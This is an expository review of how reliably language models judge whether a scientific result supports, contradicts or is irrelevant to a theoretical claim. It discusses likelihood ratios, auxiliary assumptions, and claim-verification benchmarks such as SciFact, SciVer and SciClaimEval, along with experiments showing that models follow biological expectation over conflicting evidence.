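# How reliably language models judge whether a result bears on a theoretical claim

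## What it means for a result to bear on a claim

A result bears on a claim when learning the result should change how probable the claim is. Scientists make this judgement when they choose which papers to cite, weigh one study against another, or object in a review that a paper's experiments don't support its conclusions. Large language models now do much of this work, including searching the literature, matching results to claims, combining findings and reviewing papers. How far anyone should rely on them for it depends largely on how well they make this judgement. The judgement is hardest when the claim is theoretical, meaning a general statement about how something works that researchers can test only through its predictions.

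### A model rates a paper

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) introduces Theorizer, a system that reads research papers and proposes theories from them. A language model derived predictions from each theory. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked the predictions against newer papers, rating each paper as supporting a prediction, contradicting it or giving no evidence.

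One of the theories was that students using tutoring software built on language models feel more social presence, engage more and are more motivated when they talk with several simulated characters (a teacher, an assistant, some classmates) than when they talk with one. It led to the prediction that making the roles more diverse, for instance by adding classmates to a teacher and an assistant, should raise engagement or social presence. Under the rubric, a paper counted as a test only if it systematically varied the diversity of roles and measured engagement or social presence for each configuration.

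Claude examined 14 papers, found no evidence in 13 of them and rated one as support. That paper described OnlineMate, a set of AI companions for online learners. In the passage Claude quoted as evidence, students reached higher cognitive levels with several agents than with one, but the gain flattened beyond four agents and began to reverse beyond six. This result concerns the number of agents rather than the diversity of their roles, and students' cognitive level rather than their engagement or social presence. Claude ignored both differences in its explanation and concluded that the result directly supports the prediction that role diversity increases "engagement/outcomes".

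Jansen and colleagues present the case as a worked example of their method, not as a mistake. They score each prediction by its precision, the number of supporting papers divided by the number that either support or contradict it, which here is 1 out of 1. The same OnlineMate figure is the only support for a second prediction, that too many agents make learning less efficient. So the theory's perfect average precision of 1.0 comes from counting one figure in one paper twice, once for each prediction.

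The paper may still be relevant. Systems with more agents may tend to have more roles, and students who reach higher cognitive levels may well be more engaged, so the result could slightly raise the probability of the theory. But the word "supports" covers several different judgements without distinguishing them.

### Five judgements inside one question

The most basic question is *relevance*, or whether the result changes the probability of the claim at all. For OnlineMate, this depends on whether the number of agents is evidence about the diversity of their roles.

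*Direction* is whether a result raises or lowers the probability of a claim, and it depends on how the claim is worded as much as on the result. For example, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked a model whether the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of a gene, SGMS2, in one line of colorectal cancer cells. Two earlier experiments had found that the drug raised the gene's activity in other cell lines. Those findings count against the hypothesis, but they would support a hypothesis that the drug raises the gene's activity. The model put the probability of a decrease at 20%, and the experiment that settled the question found an increase.

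The two earlier experiments also differ in *weight*, or how much each should change our belief in the claim, and recording both as "contradicts" loses this difference. One found an increase of about 78%, with very high statistical significance. The other found an increase of about 11% and barely reached the usual threshold for significance.

*Sufficiency* is a property of the complete record of evidence, while relevance is a property of a single item. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from legal scholarship. In its example, a user asks an AI assistant how many days a camera part took to arrive. One stored record shows that the part was ordered on February 5, and another shows that it arrived on February 10. Each date is relevant, but the assistant needs both to answer the question. A theory needs far more than two records, and it is much harder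 to say when the record is complete.

Finally, *scope* is the set of populations, conditions and measures to which a result or a claim applies. Theorizer attaches a scope to every law it proposes. The scope of the tutoring law includes both schools and universities, which is too broad for a law based on one study of one system. Whether two results conflict also depends on scope. If one paper reports that a drug raises a protein and another that it lowers the same protein, both can be true if the doses, tissues, time points or measurements differ, as Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) point out in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*. A reader who doesn't check for such differences will find contradictions that don't exist, or attribute real ones to the wrong difference.

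### How much a result should move belief

Relevance, direction and weight turn out to be three readings of one number. Write H for the claim and E for the result. The likelihood ratio is

P(E|H) / P(E|not H),

the probability of seeing the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form: the odds on the claim after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was, so the result is irrelevant. Above 1 the result favours the claim, and below 1 it counts against it. The distance from 1 gives the weight.

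People and models tend to overlook the denominator. A result that a theory predicts supports the theory only if the result was less likely without it. For example, students might do better with four AI companions than with one because four companions give more hints, with social presence playing no part. The more plausible that explanation is, the closer the ratio comes to 1.

For a broad theory, the denominator is also the hardest part to determine. "Not H" covers every rival account, including ones nobody has thought of, and each rival gives the result a different probability. Two competent scientists can agree on every detail of an experiment and still give its result different weights because they have different rivals in mind.

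The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Using logarithms is convenient because the weights of separate results can be added, provided the results are independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false. Weight is usually measured in decibans, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, a unit Alan Turing devised for codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them. A weight of zero means the result is irrelevant, and a negative weight counts against the claim.

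Igoe and colleagues use this scale to measure how models respond to evidence. They ask a model for its probability before and after it sees each new result, convert both answers to log odds, and subtract the first from the second. A move from 50% to 20%, for instance, is a weight of −6.0 decibans. This separates the effect of the evidence from the model's prior belief, so a model isn't credited with reading the evidence well just because it already knew the answer. The method treats a scientific belief as a single probability. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that belief in the ordinary sense is richer, but they accept the simplification because it makes the judgement measurable.

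### Support is weaker than entailment

One statement entails another if the second cannot be false when the first is true. Evidential support requires only a likelihood ratio above 1, meaning that the result is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A blood test result can strongly support a diagnosis without entailing it. No list of results entails a general theory, because the theory also covers cases that nobody has observed.

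Research on automatic fact-checking has often worked somewhere between these two relations. When annotators for *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) marked a paper's abstract as evidence for or against a claim, they had to pick out the sentences that justified the mark. An expert had to be able to "reasonably" judge those sentences as implying the claim, which leaves room for assumptions the sentences don't state. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that a pair of antiviral drugs has produced favourable clinical responses in coronavirus treatment, and the evidence is that viral loads fell after doctors gave the drugs. The passage doesn't connect viral load to how patients fare, so the reader has to supply that connection. If the connection doesn't hold, the fall in viral load doesn't support the claim.

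A premise of this kind is an auxiliary assumption, an additional assumption needed to get from a theory to a testable prediction, or from a result back to the theory. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself, but only together with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and a good deal of other theory. When the prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which of these to give up. A prediction can also come out right even though one of the background assumptions is false.

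*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests AI systems on this difficulty. The systems had to work out the thermal properties of a plate by heating it and fitting a simulator to the temperature readings. In some tasks the simulator left out real physics. For example, one sample contained a glued joint, but the simulator modeled a plate made in one piece. The best fit looked nearly perfect, but it put the plate's conductivity 12% too low. The only clue was a pattern in the small remaining errors, which peaked at about 25 times the measurement noise.

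The systems also had to state a range for each property that they were 95% sure contained the true value. On the tasks with missing physics, run at default settings, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 62% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. Opus still predicted a further, hidden measurement within its stated range in every one of these episodes, including those where it was wrong about the material. In the episodes where Opus correctly named the missing physics, its ranges for the properties contained the true value more often, but still only 77% of the time.

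### An illustration: a proxy in doubt

The most common auxiliary assumption is that a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A proxy is something researchers measure in place of a property they can't measure directly, as with viral load and recovery above. Proxies are common in psychology and medicine. They are also common in AI alignment research because, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does.

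This example uses invented numbers to show how doubt about a proxy affects how strongly a result supports a theory. Suppose that with a valid proxy, the result appears with probability 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.4 if it is false. An invalid proxy has nothing to do with the theory, so the result appears with probability 0.4 either way. Belief in the theory starts at 50%, and the proxy's validity doesn't depend on whether the theory is true.

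| Chance that the proxy is valid | P(E\|H) | P(E\|not H) | Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibans) | Belief after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The 0.6 in the middle row is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, since the proxy is as likely to be valid as not. The experiment has the same data and statistics in every row. It goes from modest evidence to none only because the assumption about the proxy's validity changes, and the paper may never mention that assumption.

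Doubt about the proxy also makes a failed prediction weaker evidence against a theory, as Duhem argued. If the result does not appear and the proxy is certainly valid, belief in the theory falls from 50% to 25%. If there is a 50% chance that the proxy is valid, belief falls only to 40%.

A reader who assumes the proxy is valid reports 67% when the right answer is 60%. That error is small for one result, but it compounds. With ten results, each using a different proxy that has an independent 50% chance of being valid, assuming that all the proxies are valid gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the theory, while allowing for the doubt gives about 58 to 1. A model that reads each paper almost correctly could therefore still be badly overconfident about the theory when it combines them.

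### Turning the judgement into a test

To test a model, researchers need many pairs of claims and evidence with known answers. For scientific claims, this work started with SciFact, which Wadden and colleagues released in 2020. It contains 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, drawn largely from biomedicine. Annotators took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote them as short claims, without looking at the cited paper's abstract. Different annotators then read each claim beside the cited abstract and labelled the pair as supported, refuted or lacking information. Papers usually cite work that agrees with them, so refutations were scarce, and an expert added more by negating existing claims. In the final dataset, 556 claims are supported, 337 are refuted and 516 lack enough information.

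Several of these choices limit how much SciFact can show about judging theoretical claims. Each claim had to state one finding that a single source could verify, which rules out most theoretical claims. The labels describe how an abstract relates to a claim, not whether the claim is true, because settling the truth of a scientific claim would take a systematic review by a team of experts. The dataset therefore doesn't test judgements of sufficiency. No claim has both a supporting and a contradicting abstract, so models never had to deal with conflicting evidence. A high score on SciFact is good evidence that a model can judge an abstract's relevance and direction when the claim is specific, but little evidence of how well it makes the other judgements.

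Later tests vary the labels, and the simplest scheme has two, support and refute. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* for 718 claims whose answers come from expert-curated databases and reflect the consensus of a field. A model may also answer "uncertain", which counts as abstaining. They found that one abstract is a poor guide to consensus. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a single expert-chosen abstract for each of 406 claims in molecular biology, its verdicts matched the consensus 60.3% of the time. When it read five abstracts from an ordinary search instead, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both conditions the model refuted too many claims because it treated a lack of support as evidence against them.

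Three-label schemes, such as SciFact's or the one in the tutoring example, have a separate label for irrelevant evidence. Four-label schemes add one for conflicting evidence, to distinguish it from missing evidence. "Conflicting" and "not enough evidence" are both non-directional verdicts, meaning that they favour neither side. None of these schemes measures how strong the evidence is. A result that barely favours a claim gets the same "supports" label as one that nearly settles it, which is why Igoe and colleagues ask for probabilities instead.

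The scores that researchers report measure different things. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the reference labels. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the real cases that it finds. *SciFact-Open* (2022), which extends SciFact, uses F1 to score how well models both find and label the relevant abstracts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

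AUROC measures how well a model ranks true hypotheses above false ones (discrimination), but not how closely its stated probabilities match how often the hypotheses prove true (calibration). A model can therefore have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are too inaccurate to act on.

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Wadden and colleagues had annotators label 232 of SciFact's pairs a second time, kappa was 0.75, so even trained people reading short abstracts with specific claims sometimes disagree about whether a result bears on a claim. Models that grade other models' answers can reach a higher kappa when they are given the correct answers. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about solar-cell data, Claude Opus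 reached a kappa of 0.982 with a computed answer key. Without a key, the frontier model among the graders accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries.

### Four views

There are four views of how far to trust models to judge whether a result bears on a claim. The first is that they judge well when given both the claim and the evidence. The second is that they follow wording and expectation more than the evidence. The experiments of Zeevi and colleagues support this view more strongly for some models than for others. Igoe and colleagues hold a third view, that models mostly lack the skill of weighing evidence but can learn it through training. The fourth and most pessimistic view, which Bowkis and colleagues defend for alignment research, is that models will make errors on theoretical questions and their human reviewers are unlikely to notice them.

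## The view that models judge well when the claim and the evidence are supplied

The most favourable view is that a good language model can already judge whether a result bears on a claim when given a short, explicit claim and the evidence needed to check it. If this is right, people should use models now for the many checks that take this form, because models do them quickly, cheaply and in much the same way each time.

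Few researchers hold this view without conditions. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *SciTrue*. After entering a contest in checking claims against tables and figures, they concluded that reading the images is no longer the main difficulty, that the measured scores understate what models can do, and that better models would fix only a small share of the remaining errors. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) say in *SCIVER* that the best models match humans, but only on the simpler questions. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* concludes that models grade scientific answers well only when they have the correct answer and a precise rule for applying it. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), who ran the contest that Bao and colleagues entered, call checking a single claim against its evidence "an open problem" in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval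 Task*.

### Four benchmarks

The contest used a dataset from *SciClaimEval*, in which Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired claims from papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine with the table or figure that each claim describes. To create cases where the evidence doesn't support the claim, they edited the evidence, for example by changing a number in a table or swapping two names in a chart's legend. Most earlier datasets contain edited claims instead, often with a word such as "not" added, and a model can learn to spot such edits without reading the evidence.

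SciVer, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers computer science. Experts wrote claims that a reader can check only with a table or chart. Checking some claims requires a single value, while others require several sources, a chain of inferences or knowledge of the field. The experts then introduced errors into true claims to make false ones.

The other two benchmarks use abstracts as evidence. *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, a December 2025 workshop paper by Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues, presents MSVEC2, a set of claims from fact-checking websites and science news. *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) presents CliniFact, a set of claims based on clinical trial results and linked to publications. A claim might be that a treatment works better than a placebo.

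| Benchmark | Size | Labels | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciClaimEval | 1,664 samples from 180 papers | supported, refuted | F1 of 87.9 on tables, 89.6 on figures | F1 of 86.3 (Claude Fable 5) |
| SciVer | 3,000 claims from 1,113 papers | entailed, refuted | 93.8% accuracy | 77.7% accuracy (o4-mini, 2025) |
| MSVEC2 | 138 claims | supports, refutes, not enough information | F1 of 66, 53 and 68 on the three labels | F1 of 80, 74 and 82 (GPT-4o) |
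| CliniFact | 1,970 claims from 992 trials | evidence, not enough information, inconclusive | – | 80.2% accuracy (BioBERT), 53.6% (Llama 3 70B) |

The SciClaimEval scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the labels and gives each label equal weight.

SciClaimEval offers the best support for the view. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, comes within a few points of the human annotators on it. The comparison is rough, because the annotators labelled only 80 samples and Bao and colleagues gave the models each table's contents as text as well as an image. Models used to find figures harder than tables. o4-mini, the best model in the original tests, had an F1 of 81.7 on tables and 75.4 on figures, but Fable 5's accuracy differs by only 1.8 points between the two. Gemma-4-31B, a model that anyone can download, matches GPT-5.5 with an F1 of 84.5.

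Newer models have not done better on SciVer. *ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 62.9% for GPT-5.4, both below the 73.9% it measured for the much older GPT-4o. On the claims that need knowledge of the field, GPT-5.4 scored 53.5%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be worse than GPT-4o at reading papers, but it may apply a stricter standard than the annotators did when it decides whether evidence is enough. Training on the task helps, though some models gain much more than others. The best trained versions of two small open models from the Qwen3.5 family scored 81% and 84%, while those of three other small models scored between 73% and 76%. All are well below the experts' 93.8%, which comes from two people judging 40 claims.

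Zhou and colleagues also tested the view more directly. They had GPT-5.5 write out the evidence on which each of 300 claims depended, then gave this text to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in place of the images. The model judged only 60.3% of the claims correctly, although it had found the relevant evidence for 83% of them when it worked from the images. Training raised its accuracy with the written evidence to 71.7%. A frontier model might do much better, but the result shows that supplying the evidence doesn't by itself make the judgement easy.

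The MSVEC2 result supports this view less strongly than it appears to. The people the models beat were 23 college students, mostly engineering majors, not experts. GPT-4o also correctly judged 90% of the claims as true or false without seeing any abstract, compared with 71% for the students, so some of its success with the abstracts may come from answers learned in training. Both the students and most of the models did worst on abstracts that refute the claim. Curtis and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet good enough for reliable use, though all of those models are now old.

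### Small models on a laptop

The CliniFact scores are also out of date. BioBERT, a small biomedical model that picks a label rather than writing an answer, outperformed Llama 3 70B, which suggested that general chatbots were poor at this work. In November 2026, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar published *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, which tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, each small enough to run on a laptop's graphics chip. The models were 79% to 84% accurate on CliniFact claims without any training on the task. However, the test was easier than the original because it left out the 383 claims that CliniFact labels inconclusive.

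The full comparison covered 2,035 claims from CliniFact and SciFact. For each claim, a search step picked the five most relevant sentences from the source text, and every model was given the same five. Qwen3 8B had the highest macro-F1, at 0.79, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 0.72 and Mistral 7B at 0.64. A specialised entailment model, built to decide whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.32.

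The entailment model failed for two reasons. It read each sentence separately, so it couldn't combine them. The scoring rule then compared the evidence for the claim with the evidence against it, and ignored how often the model had called a sentence neutral. In one case the model put 97% of its probability on neutral, and the rule still returned "support" based on the remaining 3%. Of the 1,025 claims without enough evidence, the model labelled 978 as supported or contradicted.

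Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues combined the two kinds of model, hoping to make the verdicts safer. Their rule returned "support" or "contradict" only when both models agreed, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.74. When the two models gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for Qwen3 alone, but they agreed on less than a third of the claims.

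Qwen3's errors were mostly cautious. It called a third of the supported claims unproven, but labelled only 2 of the 152 contradicted claims as supported. Cautious errors are probably better for someone screening papers. The scores may overstate the models' ability, though, because all the contradicted claims came from SciFact and all the claims without enough evidence came from CliniFact. A model could score higher by picking up on differences in how the two datasets word their claims.

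### Comparing two versions is easier than judging one

In the SciClaimEval contest, 14 teams submitted systems, which the organisers ranked by pair accuracy. To score on a pair, a system had to accept the claim with the original evidence and reject it with the edited version. The two best systems reached 98.1%, but both used a shortcut. Almost every claim appeared twice, once with each version, so a system could compare the versions and label the better one as supported. The best system that judged each version separately reached 73.8%.

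That gap of 24 points arises partly because the measure is strict. A system that is right about 86% of individual samples, roughly what the best independent system scored, will get both halves of a pair right about 74% of the time if its errors are independent. By the same arithmetic, human annotators with scores of 88 to 90 would get 77% to 80% of pairs right. The organisers are right that the contest's top scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, where a reviewer sees a single version of a table, but good systems may still be fairly close to people at judging a single version.

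In an experiment by Bao and colleagues, a combination of three models got 72.2% of pairs right when it judged each version separately, and 93.5% when the same models' scores were used only to rank the two versions. Making the models uniformly stricter or more lenient improved the separate judgments by at most half a percentage point. So the models usually gave the better evidence a higher score, but the score that separated good evidence from bad varied from one claim to the next, which makes a single score a poor guide to whether the evidence is good enough.

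Models may be able to avoid most of the remaining errors. Bao and colleagues examined about 28 pairs that an earlier version of their system got wrong even after comparing the versions. In most of them, an annotator had swapped labels in a legend or on an axis. They call these swaps undetectable because the edited chart looks consistent. But the task is to say whether the chart supports the claim, which doesn't require knowing that anyone altered it. If a swapped legend makes the claim false, someone who reads the edited chart correctly can see that. Ho and colleagues, the organisers, say that most of the mismatches are "relatively easy for humans to identify, even without paired evidence".

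Bao and colleagues make a stronger case about mistakes in the dataset. In one pair, the edit made a result more statistically significant and left the claim true, but the claim was still labelled as refuted. The organisers later removed a small number of samples, leaving 1,633. But the audit covers only the errors that remained when the two versions were compared, and models make far more errors when they judge one version alone.

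Their work also shows how easily a test of this kind can mislead. In their first run, Fable 5 appeared to get 99.4% of pairs right. They found this implausible, checked their software and discovered that it had used hidden information about which samples belonged together. The corrected figure was 74.4%.

### Grading with an answer key

The highest scores come from the study of questions about solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. The researchers used 45,441 records of experimental devices to compute the answers to 755 questions. Some questions were about one device's efficiency, and others were about a median across many papers, a comparison of two materials or a trend over several years. Qwen3-14B answered every question under six set-ups, five of which let it look things up, and only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

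Claude Opus 5.5 then graded the answers. In one condition it had the computed answer and a tolerance rule that, for example, allowed an error of 1% for a single value or 5% for a median and required counts to match exactly. It accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the right ones, which gives the kappa of 0.982. With only the question and the answer, kappa fell to 0.557. Adding up to eight passages from the literature raised it only to 0.576, and Opus still rejected a third of the correct answers. Without the computed answer, its verdicts on comparisons and trends were no better than chance.

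These results are weaker evidence for or against the view than they first appear. A judge given the key only has to compare two answers under a stated rule, because somebody else has already weighed the evidence. Without the key, the judge has to rely on eight passages, which are relevant but can't settle a question about the median of hundreds of papers, so no reader could have done well. The right response would often have been that the evidence doesn't settle the question, but the judge could answer only "correct" or "incorrect".

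Questions about a single paper are a fairer test, and Opus still accepted 30% of the wrong answers to these when it had the passages. Papers on solar cells report many devices, including controls and early versions, and a wrong answer often gives a real number for the wrong device. Checking the number alone will not reveal that it belongs to a different device.

The study also had Opus grade 300 answers a second time. It repeated 99.7% of its verdicts with the key and 97.7% with the passages, even though many of its verdicts with the passages were wrong. Overall totals can also hide these errors. With the passages, Opus estimated that 20.8% of the answers were correct, almost exactly the true figure, because it accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones.

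### What instructions and training add

Most of these benchmarks test only whether evidence supports a claim. *ScienceJudge* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a contest task that also requires systems to identify what is wrong with an unsupported claim. A system reads an AI-written paragraph alongside text, captions and images from a paper, then labels each sentence as supported, contradicting the evidence, naming something the evidence doesn't mention, overstating the scope of a finding, or asserting a cause or mechanism that the evidence doesn't establish. Errors of scope and causation matter most for theoretical claims, which are usually broad and often causal.

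The contest's score averages macro-F1 with the share of paragraphs in which every label is right. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, scored 0.26 before training on 3,000 labelled paragraphs and 0.81 afterwards. Cai and colleagues then raised the score to 0.84 by adding training examples, which they made by inserting typical errors into supported sentences.

GPT-5.5 improved almost as much without training, from 0.28 with a generic prompt to 0.74 with instructions that explained how to tell commonly confused labels apart. Much of its initial failure therefore came from lacking the contest's definitions. For example, the contest counts a sentence that describes a finding correctly but cites Figure 5 instead of Figure 4 as naming an unsupported entity, which might not be obvious without the definitions. The instructions worked less well for scope errors, on which GPT-5.5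 had an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.80 for the small trained model.

The final system combined seven predictors, and developing it cost about $43 in GPT-5.5 fees. It scored 0.87 on the researchers' own test data and won the contest with 0.69. Some drop was likely, since the researchers had also used that data to tune the system. But the official score is the average of 0.52 in the contest's first phase and 0.86 in its second, and the next two systems' scores differed similarly between phases. Performance evidently depends heavily on which examples a system is tested on, even when the task and the labels stay the same.

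### How much scientific work takes this form

Researchers removed unclear cases from several of these tests. Curtis and colleagues dropped 62 of their original 200 claims, including those that combined several claims or needed more context. SciClaimEval's annotators set aside claims that use subjective terms such as "large margin". Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left out inconclusive claims and those whose evidence spans several papers. Removing such claims is sensible when building a test, but theoretical claims tend to share their features.

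Two-label tests also do not distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. In SciClaimEval, "refuted" means that the edited evidence no longer supports the claim. Under the original SciVer prompt, models are to treat missing evidence as a reason to reject a claim. Ai and colleagues warn that systems limited to two labels will misjudge claims when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting, but their "refute" label covers both contradiction and a substantive lack of support. A model could score perfectly under any of these schemes without being able to tell an irrelevant result from one that contradicts the claim.

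A correct label can also rest on poor reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) reports a small check in which GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B each recognised most of a set of incorrect scientific claims as incorrect. Their reasoning matched human reasoning far less often (65% of the time for GPT-5, 28% for Opus and 12% for Qwen). This matters mainly to someone who plans to apply the model's reasoning to a new case rather than use only the label.

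The best answer to these objections is that much real work takes this form. Reviewers have to check that a paper's sentences match its tables, authors could run the same check before submitting, and people who use AI to draft summaries need to compare each sentence with its source. None of these checks requires a judgement about theory. Their usefulness would depend on how often such mismatches occur in published papers, which Ho and colleagues say is unclear. If 5% of claims didn't match their evidence, and a model judged 86% of both good and bad claims correctly, it would catch 43 of the 50 mismatches in 1,000 claims but also flag 133 sound claims. About three in four warnings would then be false. That is acceptable if a person looks at each warning, but not if the warnings automatically count against a paper. A human checker who was right 89% of the time would also raise more false alarms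 than true ones.

A more ambitious answer is that researchers can break a theoretical question into bounded ones by deriving predictions from the theory and checking each against a paper. Theorizer does this. In its tutoring example, Claude had an explicit prediction, a paper and a rubric, but still counted a study that didn't meet the rubric. We can't tell from one case how common such errors are, but this one happened under conditions in which, according to this view, models should do well.

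## The view that models follow wording and expectation more than evidence

Published claims that sound plausible are often true, so a model could label many claims correctly by judging how plausible they sound or how confidently their authors word them. On the second view, models often do this, so their verdicts are reliable only when the evidence matches expectation. When the two conflict, which is when a reader most needs the evidence, models tend to follow expectation.

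High scores on ordinary tests don't exclude this view, because models can do well on some tests without seeing most of the evidence. Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance. The models were right 96% or 97% of the time with the title and abstract, and 79% to 88% of the time with the title alone. Always answering "positive" would have scored 58%. Some titles announce the result, and the models may have recognised well-known trials from training, so the title-only answers weren't all guesses.

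*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious shortcut. A scientific claim usually has several parts, and the evidence has to support all of them. Test designers tend to write the false claims in a test by changing the most prominent part, so a model can get a perfect score by checking only that part. Liu and colleagues wrote claims in which the evidence supported the prominent part but contradicted a less prominent one. Models with near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks accepted too many of these claims.

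### Twelve laboratories and an unexpected answer

The most direct test makes evidence conflict with expectation and keeps everything else fixed. Zeevi and colleagues did this with a puzzle about laboratory records.

In the simplest form of the task, laboratories A, B and C have repeated some of one another's experiments under the same conditions, so the true effect in a shared experiment is the same in both laboratories. A copying accident may have flipped every sign in some laboratories' records, turning increases into decreases and vice versa. The goal is to work out which laboratories have flipped records.

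If A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, then either both have flipped records or neither does. Suppose B and C also agree on an experiment they share, but A and C disagree on theirs. The two agreements imply that A and C both have flipped records or neither does, while the disagreement implies that exactly one of them does. No answer fits all three comparisons, so a solver has to look for the answer that fits the most. Here, six of the eight possible answers tie for the best fit, with two comparisons each.

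The real test has 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. Of these constraints, 22 are comparisons of this kind and two are the states of individual laboratories, which the model learns at the start. Zeevi and colleagues scored all 4,096 possible answers for every case and kept only the cases in which one answer satisfied 23 constraints, another satisfied 22 and the rest satisfied at most 21.

Zeevi and colleagues then turned each comparison into two short reports, one from each laboratory, without indicating which reports belonged together. In one pair, both laboratories measured the activity of the gene CXCL10 six hours after treating cells with poly(I:C), a molecule that mimics a virus. If both reported a fall, the researchers could change both reports to a rise. The laboratories would still agree, so the constraint would stay the same, but the reports would fit what biologists expect.

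They reversed selected pairs in this way to make two versions of each of 48 cases. In the biology-favoured version, the rival answer matched expected biology in 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports than the best-supported answer did. In the neutral version, the number of matches differed by at most one report. The table gives the share of cases in which each model found the best-supported answer, with all 12 laboratories correct.

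| What the model received | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints, stated directly | 96% | 90% |
| Biology-favoured prose | 27% | 65% |
| Neutral prose | 79% | 77% |
| Biology-favoured prose and a request to formalise the problem | 44% | 88% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that the experiments are paired | 92% | 85% |

Opus 5 could solve the puzzle, but it erred systematically when biology favoured the rival answer. It gave that answer in 34 of the 48 cases, compared with one case in the neutral prose. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse when biology favoured the rival, but the 12-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

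The fault seems to extend beyond the models first tested. Zeevi and colleagues ran the same test on four more, and all four scored higher with neutral prose than with biology-favoured prose. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 31% to 79%, Claude Sonnet 5 from 0% to 69%, GPT-5.6 Terra from 27% to 60%, and GPT-5.5 from 13% to 31%. Including the models tested earlier, the average gain was 56 points for the three Claude models and 22 for the three GPT models.

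That is a large gap, but most of the evidence for the GPT family comes from Sol. In the biology-favoured prose, Terra chose the rival in 34 cases, exactly as often as Opus 5. Terra and GPT-5.5 also solved only 73% of the puzzles when given the constraints directly, so expectation is not their only problem. Sol had helped write the experiment descriptions and propose which direction biology would predict. Zeevi and colleagues later tested it in fresh sessions, but it may still find prose it helped write easier to read. They treat the difference between families as a description of these six models only.

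A better reply is that the fault is easy to fix. The added sentence about pairing raised Opus 5's score from 44% to 92%, even though it doesn't reveal which reports belong together and the biology still favours the rival. If the earlier errors had come from giving the biology more weight than one broken constraint, the added sentence shouldn't have changed the answer so often. More likely, Opus failed to line up the reports and answered from expectation instead. Zeevi and colleagues saw only final answers, so they can't confirm this.

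The fix has limits. With the same sentence, Opus 4.8 reached only 69% and Sonnet 5 only 63%. Whoever writes the sentence must also already know how the experiments relate to one another, which is often what a reader of a real literature is trying to find out.

### Believable conclusions and valid arguments

People make a similar mistake in logic. The premises "all students read" and "some people who read also write essays" do not imply that some students write essays, but many people accept the argument because the conclusion is true. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that an argument's subject matter influences judgements that should depend only on its form.

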